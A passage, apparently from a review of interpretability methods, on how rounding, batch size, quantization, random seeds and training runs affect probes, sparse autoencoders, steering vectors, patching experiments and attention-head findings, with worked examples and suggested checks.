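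| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At token 20, about nine times as many verdicts changed as you would infer from the accuracy figure, because changes in the two directions nearly balanced (6,671 against 6,813). The text had diverged in about a fifth of the comparisons, and these produced about 96% of the changed verdicts. In those cases, the probe was reading activations from a different text, so most of the instability came from the input. Researchers studying generated text can avoid this by saving the text once and feeding the same tokens to the model for every measurement.

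The effect of batch size depended strongly on the number format. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed 0.14% of verdicts on prompts and 3.6% of verdicts at token 20. In float16, the figures were 0.018% and 0.63%. Activations also changed about eight times as much in bfloat16 as in float16, which matches float16's three extra fraction bits (2³ = 8). In float32, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

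That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it counts each of 1,870 test texts 108 times (three models, three pairs of batch sizes, three kinds of probe and four positions). For Llama and Qwen, nearly all the prompt activations were also bit-for-bit identical, so verdicts based on those could not have changed. Still, the result is convincing for this setup, because no generated token changed either and the remaining activation differences were tiny.

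Khatri lists several limits. All the runs used the same software, and batches of 4 to 16 are small for a commercial server. The two larger models needed a different GPU for float32, so their comparisons between float32 and the 16-bit formats also include a change of hardware. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest float16 value, so Khatri excluded its float16 runs. The comparison of individual verdicts covers only the final layer and probes trained on float32 activations. The records include only four token positions, so some texts counted as the same may have differed between those positions. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study cannot show whether a change of 0.47 points is small compared with the change from retraining with another random seed.

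The choice of task may matter most. Most reviews and messages were probably far from the probes' decision boundaries, so a small change in the activations would not alter their classification. Khatri expects more classifications to change in safety monitoring, where the examples are harder and developers set strict limits on false alarms.

### When rounding dominates

A decision with a wide margin can absorb rounding error, but a small difference between large activations cannot. Model merging provides an example. It combines two specialised versions of a model by adding both sets of weight changes to the original weights. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, wanted to know how much the two changes interact in each layer, so the study gave the same input to four versions of the layer and calculated

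interaction = merged − first specialised − second specialised + original

If four outputs were 10.41, 10.25, 10.14 and 10.00, the interaction would be 10.41 − 10.25 − 10.14 + 10.00 = 0.02. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so the outputs would round to 10.4375, 10.25, 10.125 and 10.00. The interaction would then appear to be 0.0625, about three times its true size.

Zhu found an even larger error in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Recomputing the layers in float32 reduced the interaction to 14–23% of its bfloat16 value. It also changed the interaction's direction: the median cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.15 to 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Rounding error had a similar size in all conditions, which made the bfloat16 results look consistent. They ranged only from 0.0101 to 0.0116, compared with 0.0012 to 0.0040 in float32.

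Zhu argues that differences between conditions can survive rounding errors, since similar errors cancel in the subtraction. Ratios are less robust. In float32, the interactions of two pairs of tasks differed by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9, but in bfloat16 they differed by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.15.

Gradients can also be sensitive to numerical precision, which matters for methods such as EAP-IG that use them to approximate patching effects. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared bfloat16 and float32 gradients in the lowest 12 layers of Gemma-4-12B on five prompts with images. The cosine similarity between them ranged from −0.20 to 0.37, so they pointed in largely unrelated directions. This may not apply to text, since gradients on short text prompts were stable in a related test that added small amounts of noise.

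Generated text is also sensitive to small numerical differences, because a model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens and the top two are often almost equally probable. Once one token changes, everything after it may change as well. In Khatri's study, changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, about 15 times the rate at which it changed probe verdicts on the same activations. By token 20, the output had changed for 25% of the texts.

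Long generations give small numerical differences more chances to change the output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues tested four models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The models always chose the most probable next token. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32. In bfloat16, the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

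The 9.15 points correspond to fewer than three problems, so the small test exaggerates the effect on accuracy. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in bfloat16, although the text diverged on more than 90% of the problems. Different chains of thought often led to equally accurate results, but an interpretability study that reads activations from them would be studying different texts.

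Even in float32, the text diverged on 2.2% of the MATH500 problems. This is compatible with Khatri's result of no divergence, because Yuan and colleagues also varied the GPUs and allowed up to 32,768 tokens instead of 20. Float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in bfloat16 and converting them to float32 for each calculation. This method used 34% less memory than full float32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

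### Measuring the noise floor

A noise floor is the size of the effect that rounding alone can produce. A researcher can measure it with a few extra runs of a patching experiment:

1. Check that the runs being compared receive exactly the same tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. In tests that ran past midnight, this looked like a difference between GPUs.
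2. Patch a prompt's own activations back into it, with the same batch size and format. In the notation for patching effects, this gives S(e, x, x) = Y(x, M_e(x)) − Y(x, M_e(x)) = 0. Any other result points to a mistake in the code or a routine that varies between runs.
3. Save the prompt's own activations at one batch size and patch them into runs at other batch sizes. Compare each patched run with an unpatched run at the same batch size. The prompt has not changed, so any effect comes from rounding.
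4. Measure the real effect at several batch sizes, then repeat the experiment in float32. Many GPUs can run float32 multiplications in a less precise format called TF32, so the researcher has to turn that option off.
5. Compare the real effect with the largest effect from step 3 and with the change between formats.

Suppose two heads give these average changes in the logit difference over 100 prompts:

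| Head | Effect in bfloat16 at batch sizes 1, 8 and 32 | Largest effect of its own activations | Effect in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.20, −1.22, −1.19 | 0.02 | −1.21 |
| B | −0.03, 0.01, −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

Head A's effect is about 60 times the noise floor, so rounding is not a concern. Head B's measured effect is about as large as the floor and changes sign with the batch size, so the bfloat16 runs cannot show whether the head has any effect. The float32 estimate of −0.004 needs to be compared with a noise floor measured in float32.

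Zhu used a similar check for the interaction measurements. Zhu first required four runs with identical weights to agree exactly, then shifted each stored activation by up to half a rounding step and calculated how much the final result changed. If the measured interaction in a layer was smaller than this change, Zhu treated it as uninterpretable. Using these checks, Zhu found that one bfloat16 estimate consisted entirely of noise.

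Using more prompts can reduce the noise in a signed average. If rounding randomly adds 0.02 to some effects and subtracts 0.02 from others, the errors tend to cancel. They do not cancel if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. A head with no effect would then have an average of 0.02, however many prompts the study used. Measures of length or distance have the same problem, which helps explain why rounding inflated Zhu's results so much but left Khatri's average accuracies almost unchanged.

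### Quantization changes the model

Quantization saves memory by rounding the weights so that they take fewer bits to store. The rounded weights would change the model's answers even if the computer did all the arithmetic exactly. A quantized model is therefore a different frozen model, and testing a circuit in it shows whether the finding carries over to new weights.

Loading float32 weights in bfloat16 rounds both the weights and the arithmetic. Salishev and colleagues separated the two effects for Pythia-70M by running bfloat16 weights with float32 arithmetic. The loss was 4.56, almost the same as the original 4.55, so the increase in loss under full bfloat16 came from the arithmetic.

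Stronger quantization can affect interpretability tools even when the model still predicts text well. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, took sparse autoencoders trained on two original models and applied them unchanged to quantized versions. A feature (one entry in the autoencoder's dictionary) counted as surviving if its activations in the quantized model correlated above 0.9 with its activations on the same tokens in the original. With 6-bit weights, 62.4% of the active features survived in Pythia-70M and 51.3% in Gemma-2-2B.

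With 7-bit weights, Gemma's predictions improved slightly on the test text, but 18.7% of its features fell below the threshold. None fell below a correlation of 0.5, so quantization had mostly distorted the features rather than destroyed them. The quantized model may also still represent a concept whose feature has a low correlation, but in a direction that the old dictionary no longer matches. In either case, a researcher who has labelled features in the original model has to check them again in the quantized one.

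### Identical reruns and sampling variance

A researcher can make reruns match to the last bit by using batch-invariant routines, the same software and the same type of GPU. This helps with finding bugs and reproducing a published number. Matching reruns do not show that the number is accurate, because each one repeats the same rounding errors. For example, Pythia-70M's loss of 6.68 in bfloat16 was exactly repeatable.

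It also doesn't show how the result would change with other prompts. If rounding added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each effect in the earlier example of five prompt pairs, the standard error would rise from 0.2415 to 0.2417. Eliminating that noise would reduce the standard error by less than 0.1%, while testing 15 more prompt pairs would halve it.

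## Random seeds in probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Two researchers who train sparse autoencoders on the same activations from a frozen model can get different dictionaries, even with identical arithmetic, because each autoencoder starts from random weights. Researchers also fit probes and steering vectors to activations, and the results depend on the examples and settings they choose.

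### Where the variation enters

A sparse autoencoder's encoder converts an activation into a coefficient for each feature, and its decoder stores each feature's direction. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them on successive batches of activations. Many different dictionaries of features are local optima, which no small change can improve, so different initial weights or a different batch order can produce a different dictionary.

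A linear probe's starting weights usually matter little, because regularisation, a penalty on large weights, normally leaves a single best solution. More of the variation comes from how the researcher splits the examples into training and test sets. If a probe's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 test examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

The penalty can also change a probe's direction without changing its accuracy. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal. A probe would make the same predictions with a weight of 1 on either entry alone or 0.5 on both. A penalty on squared weights is smallest for the equal split, while a penalty on absolute weights is the same in all three cases. A claim about which entry encodes the information might therefore fail to replicate even though the accuracy does.

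A steering vector computed from averages has no random starting point, so all its variation comes from the choice of prompts. Researchers often write the prompts in pairs, with only one of each pair showing the desired trait.

### How many features reappear

The order of features in a sparse autoencoder is arbitrary, so comparing two autoencoders requires a rule for matching their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one-to-one with the highest possible average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared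 if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. The threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is well above chance, since a random direction's best match among 32,768 others in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. It is also fairly lenient, because it corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees.

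When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature it was paired with in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. Overlap between dictionaries fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

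The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. One type shared 2% of its features with the reference when trained on 5 million tokens and 29% when trained on 50 million, although by then its reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's. Similar reconstruction quality therefore does not show that two autoencoders have learned the same features.

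Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the autoencoders started from the same random weights. If they did, new seeds would probably reduce the overlap further. Paulo and Belrose note that Google DeepMind used one seed for all the autoencoders in its Gemma Scope collection, so matches between those dictionaries may also overstate agreement.

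### Whether consistency should be a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure feature consistency routinely. Otherwise they have to label the features again for every new dictionary, and any circuit built from those features may be impossible to replicate. Their proposed measure for two dictionaries of n features is

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(a_i, b_j)| over one-to-one pairings

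where a_i and b_j are decoder directions. In Pythia-160M, the measure reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each token. Rare features were less consistent, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings according to a language model that compared their descriptions.

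A mean similarity of 0.80 is possible even when the share of matched features is low. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the mean would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and compared only decoder directions. For each type of autoencoder, they chose the settings with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one.

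They support their case with a theorem about perfect reconstruction with exactly k active features. If different combinations of k features always produce different activations, enough suitable data determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. The theorem uses k × C(d, k)² data points, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. That is 940,800 points for 16 features with 3 active at a time, and a number with more than 300 digits for 16,384 features with 64 active. Less data may be enough, since a toy test with 50,000 points recovered the features almost perfectly, but the theorem does not guarantee consistency in practice.

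Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from inconsistent features that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues show how two dictionaries can differ and both be accurate. They generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 features. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those learned from other seeds. The spare capacity allowed several good approximations of each true feature, and different seeds led to different approximations.

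Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic description is more useful when its parts are stable. This is persuasive for claims about a particular feature, such as a claim that it detects deception. Stability matters less if a researcher only needs a dictionary that reconstructs activations well or helps with a prediction task, since the researcher can test either directly.

### What happens to the features that do not return

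In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different initial weights. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if the share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

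| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU autoencoder was the most stable but explained less of the variance. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features. Researchers therefore have to measure stability for the autoencoder they use.

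Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on one token in a million hardly affects them, even if it is important on that token.

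Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Suppose one dictionary has three directions in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match. Yet either dictionary can describe every point in the plane with positive coefficients.

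In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in one plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also described other dictionaries' unstable features well. This is limited evidence, because unstable features covered about 60% of the available dimensions by the paper's measure, and random subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably.

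Longer training did not remove the problem. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features were still unstable.

### Different steering vectors with similar effects

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour as intended without being the only direction that does so. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from a linear approximation. If a researcher adds v to an activation with a small strength α, the logits change by about αJv, where the matrix J records how steeply each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

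J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of the first two entries of a three-entry activation. The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 5) both raise this sum by 2, but their cosine similarity is only 0.19.

The argument requires that such a v₀ exists. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ must have no effect on the output for any prompt of interest. To estimate how many directions qualify, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found substantial variation in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activation vectors cannot vary in more than 199 dimensions, and a direction with little natural variation may still affect the output when a researcher adds it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not prove that the directions with little variation are the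 same as those with no effect on the output.

They also tested the idea on five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random direction at right angles to v changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, and their trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. These comparisons are informative only if each vector clearly changes the scores compared with no steering, because two ineffective vectors would also give similar scores. In a further test with other kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for two traits, which they attribute to noise in the classifiers.

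The logits were much less similar than the trait scores. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering had, and in Llama 54% to 84% as far. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. Geometry alone could explain this in Qwen. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so if the logits were equally sensitive in all directions, the perpendicular addition would move them 71% as far as the replacement. In Qwen, it moved them 67% to 73% as far.

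The experiments support the claim that vectors in different directions can produce similar trait scores, but not that they produce identical outputs. Two teams whose vectors both make a model more polite may therefore have found different directions. To find out, they would have to compare the vectors themselves, and preferably the logits as well.

### Why steering works on some prompts and not others

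Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. Seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviour produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly on average. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others, so rewriting the prompts may not fix an unreliable vector.

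Behaviours were easier to steer when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs agreed more closely in direction, and when the steering direction better separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but researchers can measure both properties before steering.

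A short calculation shows why a vector can be stable and still steer poorly. If all the activation differences have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine similarity of c, then two vectors from separate sets of n prompt pairs have an expected cosine similarity of about

c / (c + (1 − c)/n)

The average similarity between one difference and the vector built from its set is about √(c + (1 − c)/n).

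| Agreement between pairs, c | Prompt pairs, n | Similarity of two vectors | Similarity of one difference to its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.32 |

With c = 0.1, using 500 pairs makes the vector almost perfectly reproducible, but it remains a poor description of most individual prompts.

### Significant results from a random network

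A method can also give consistent results on a model that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some brain regions appeared to respond because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an early transformer, after replacing all its weights with random ones. They averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

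Principal component analysis has no random seed, so repeating it on the same activations would give the same components, and the correlations would pass any test of stability. The correlations can arise because even a random network gives different words different activations, so the average depends partly on whether words such as "awful" appear. The probe's accuracy may be genuine, but it is not evidence of anything BERT learned in training.

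The appropriate control is to run the same pipeline on copies of the network with randomised weights. If B copies give scores T_1 to T_B and the trained model scores T_obs, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of copies with T_b ≥ T_obs)/(B + 1)

The dead-salmon study by Méloux and colleagues compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 randomized copies of it. On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the randomized copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly.

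With 20 copies, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 12 would need at least 239 copies to find any layer significant. It is more practical to choose one layer in advance, or to use the highest score over all layers as the test statistic for every copy.

The choice of control depends on the claim:

| Control | What stays the same | What a higher score without the control suggests |
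|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The trained activations | The activations carry information about the label |
| Randomise all the weights | The architecture and the prompts | Training made the information easier to extract |
| Randomise all but the word embeddings | The trained vector for each token as well | The later layers add to what the embeddings contain |

The third control suits claims about what the layers compute. Méloux and colleagues used it on Pythia-160M, with probes that predicted a place's location from its name. The embeddings alone contained some geographical information, but probes on the trained model's final layers predicted location better than probes on randomised layers. None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention such as ablation.

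Gerasimov and colleagues applied the random-weights control to sparse autoencoders. In a randomised GPT-2, few features were stable across seeds, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### Testing a finding across seeds

A researcher can check for both problems with one plan:

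1. Before training any copies of the tool, write down the finding, the settings, the matching rule and its threshold.
2. Train several copies and vary one source at a time. For sparse autoencoders, change the initial weights and then the data order. For probes, change the data split and the strength of the penalty. For steering vectors, draw new contrast prompts and then change the way they are written.
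3. Repeat the whole analysis with each copy, including any labelling of features, and report the share of copies in which the finding recurs.
4. If single features do not recur, test whether the groups of features span the same region or have the same effect when ablated.
5. Run the same pipeline on randomised weights and report those scores beside the originals.

The unit of inference for seed variation is the trained tool, so two dictionaries of 16,384 features provide one comparison between seeds, not 16,384 independent ones. If a feature recurs in all four of four new dictionaries, the 95% lower confidence limit on its probability of recurring is only 47%. The limit rises to 72% if it recurs in all nine of nine, and to 85% if it recurs in all 19 of 19.

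Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, and Barez and colleagues note that few published comparisons between types of autoencoder properly account for seeds. If the difference between two types is smaller than the difference between two copies of one type trained with different seeds, the seed may explain it. When compute is limited, a researcher can compare seeds on a smaller dictionary, though a larger one may be less stable.

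Suppose a researcher finds a feature in GPT-2 small that seems to detect repeated names. A match appears in seven of nine new dictionaries, so the 95% interval for the probability of recurrence is 40% to 97%. The feature identifies repeated names with 95% accuracy, while the best feature from 20 randomised networks reaches 78%. These invented results would support the claim that training gave GPT-2 small a direction related to repeated names, but they would not show that every dictionary contains this feature or that the model uses it to choose the right name.

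## Other training runs and model families

An attention head that passes every test in GPT-2 small may have no counterpart in a second GPT-2 small trained from different random weights. Researchers have to examine other models to measure this variation. Those models may differ from the original only in random seed or in nearly everything, and what researchers can conclude from agreement between models depends on how much the models differ.

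### From a new seed to a new family

| Models compared | What changes | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | The weights, from a shared starting point | Further training left the mechanism in place |
| Two seeds of one recipe | The initial weights and the data order | The recipe tends to produce the mechanism |
| Two sizes of one family | Also the number of layers, heads or dimensions | The mechanism does not depend on one size |
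| Two families | Also the data, architecture and training methods, to varying degrees | Different recipes produce the mechanism, or the families share whatever produces it |

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its attention heads keep the same positions and are easy to compare with the base model's. But finding the same mechanism in both models is weak evidence that it would arise in a new training run, because the fine-tuned model did not learn it from scratch.

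Using a new seed requires training the model from scratch. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, making ten runs per size with the originals. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed together, so a difference between two of these runs could come from either.

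Runs of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two unstable ones at 410 million parameters. The runs agreed less on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If two models choose among four options equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75). Two models with the same score can therefore behave differently on many prompts.

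### Similar accuracy, different heads

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared the ten training runs of Pythia-160M. They took pairs of indirect-object prompts with different right answers and copied the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token from one prompt to the other. A pair passed the test if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt that supplied the outputs. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate on the task, but the number of heads that had to be copied for more than 90% of pairs to pass varied between models.

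| Smallest sufficient set of heads | Number of models |
|---|---|
| One | 2 |
| Two | 4 |
| Three | 3 |
| Five (the smallest found) | 1 |

The threshold exaggerates some of these differences, since a head that succeeds on 89% of pairs falls below it and one that succeeds on 91% passes. But it cannot explain the largest ones, because the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one model and 23.6% in another.

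In the same test, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with its architecture, trained with one recipe from different seeds, needed two each. These sets include only the heads that carry the answer to the last token, so they are much smaller than the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. The number of heads also varied with model size, but it did not rise or fall steadily. To recall capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while models from the same family with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed three.

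Some of the variation between seeds may reflect when training stopped. In one run of Pythia-160M, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar turnover in the heads that handle subject-verb agreement. None of the Pythia models it examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. Comparing several checkpoints from each run would help show whether a difference between two final models lasts.

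In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across training runs without choosing a task. They trained 26 small GPT-style architectures, with 50 runs for most of them and five for the largest. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run, then averaged these similarities. In one eight-layer architecture, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5.

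Middle layers were generally the least stable. They also contained the most distinctive heads, while early and late layers contained many similar ones. Part of the difference in stability may therefore arise because heads with common patterns are easier to match well.

Variation also depended on the training recipe. When Bali and colleagues switched to a training algorithm that keeps the weights smaller, heads in the deeper models became more similar across seeds, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. An estimate of seed variation from one recipe may therefore be wrong for another.

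### What it means to have the same mechanism

These comparisons require a rule for deciding when two models have the same mechanism. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, partly inspired by how neuroscientists classify cells across animals. Induction heads illustrate most of them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after "Mary Smith met John, and Mary" it favours "Smith".

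| Correspondence | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some component does the same job, wherever it is | Models of many sizes contain induction heads |
| Position | The component is at a similar absolute or relative depth | Induction heads tend to occur at similar relative depths |
| Development | The component appears at a similar point in training | Several specialised circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens |
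| Relation | The component interacts with others in the same way | An induction head uses the output of a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configuration | The weights or activations have a similar geometry | Networks that learn to add on a clock face arrange the numbers in a circle |

Trott considers function the minimum requirement and probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement on the other criteria makes a shared mechanism more plausible, and disagreement can be informative. For example, if heads in two models do the same job but emerge at different times, researchers can look for which difference between the models caused the delay.

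### When heads emerge and where

Trott tested development and position on heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is its average attention from each token to the one before:

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)]/(n − 1)

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. Trott calculated this score on English stories for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), using 16 checkpoints from each run.

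In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, it started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. Trott correlated the highest score in each model over training and found an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes.

The position of the heads varied more. In Pythia-14M, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but with little overall consistency.

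The agreement in timing is less precise than the correlations suggest. Early Pythia checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000, so the test could easily miss a difference of a few hundred steps. Any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and level off will also correlate highly. All the runs used the same training text and batch size, which may have helped to set the timing. The results show that the timing is robust to the seed and fairly robust to model size, but they don't show that it would hold under a different training recipe.

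Trott also tested what predicts a high correlation between two models. This analysis treated all 630 pairs of runs as independent, although many pairs share a run, so its p-values are too small. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether they affect the models' predictions in the same way, which is the one correspondence Trott considers necessary.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern in heads that help resolve ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective shows whether the lamb is food or an animal. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the adjective in nine seeds of Pythia-14M, using all 154 checkpoints. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer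 4 in the rest.

A paper that studied only one of these models could have reported that a head in layer 3 resolves ambiguous nouns, and that claim would have failed in about half of the others. The claim that some head in layer 3 or 4 attends to the adjective would have held in many more of them. Rivière and Trott ablated such heads in the main release of Pythia-14M and showed that they matter, but did not repeat the ablations in the nine other seeds.

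Repeating the experiments in Pythia-410M gave partly different results. The heads emerged at a similar point in training in both models, but ablating the chosen heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in the small model as in the large one. Some heads in the large model still attended to the informative word when it was a verb or when other words separated it from the noun, while the small model's heads were much less flexible.

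### One algorithm or two

Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on the level of description. Researchers have debated this for small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2.

One solution, called the Clock, places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that similar networks often use a different method, the Pizza, which averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°, half of 420°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line. Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers varied network width and attention strength.

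*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods, which had looked like unrelated solutions to one task, carry out the same more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 11 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and several do when divided by 4, but only the number 2 does both. In the networks, groups of neurons respond to different sets of roughly equivalent answers, and the overlap between the sets identifies the right one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which trained 100 seeds for each of several models, also concludes that a shared solution is likely for this task.

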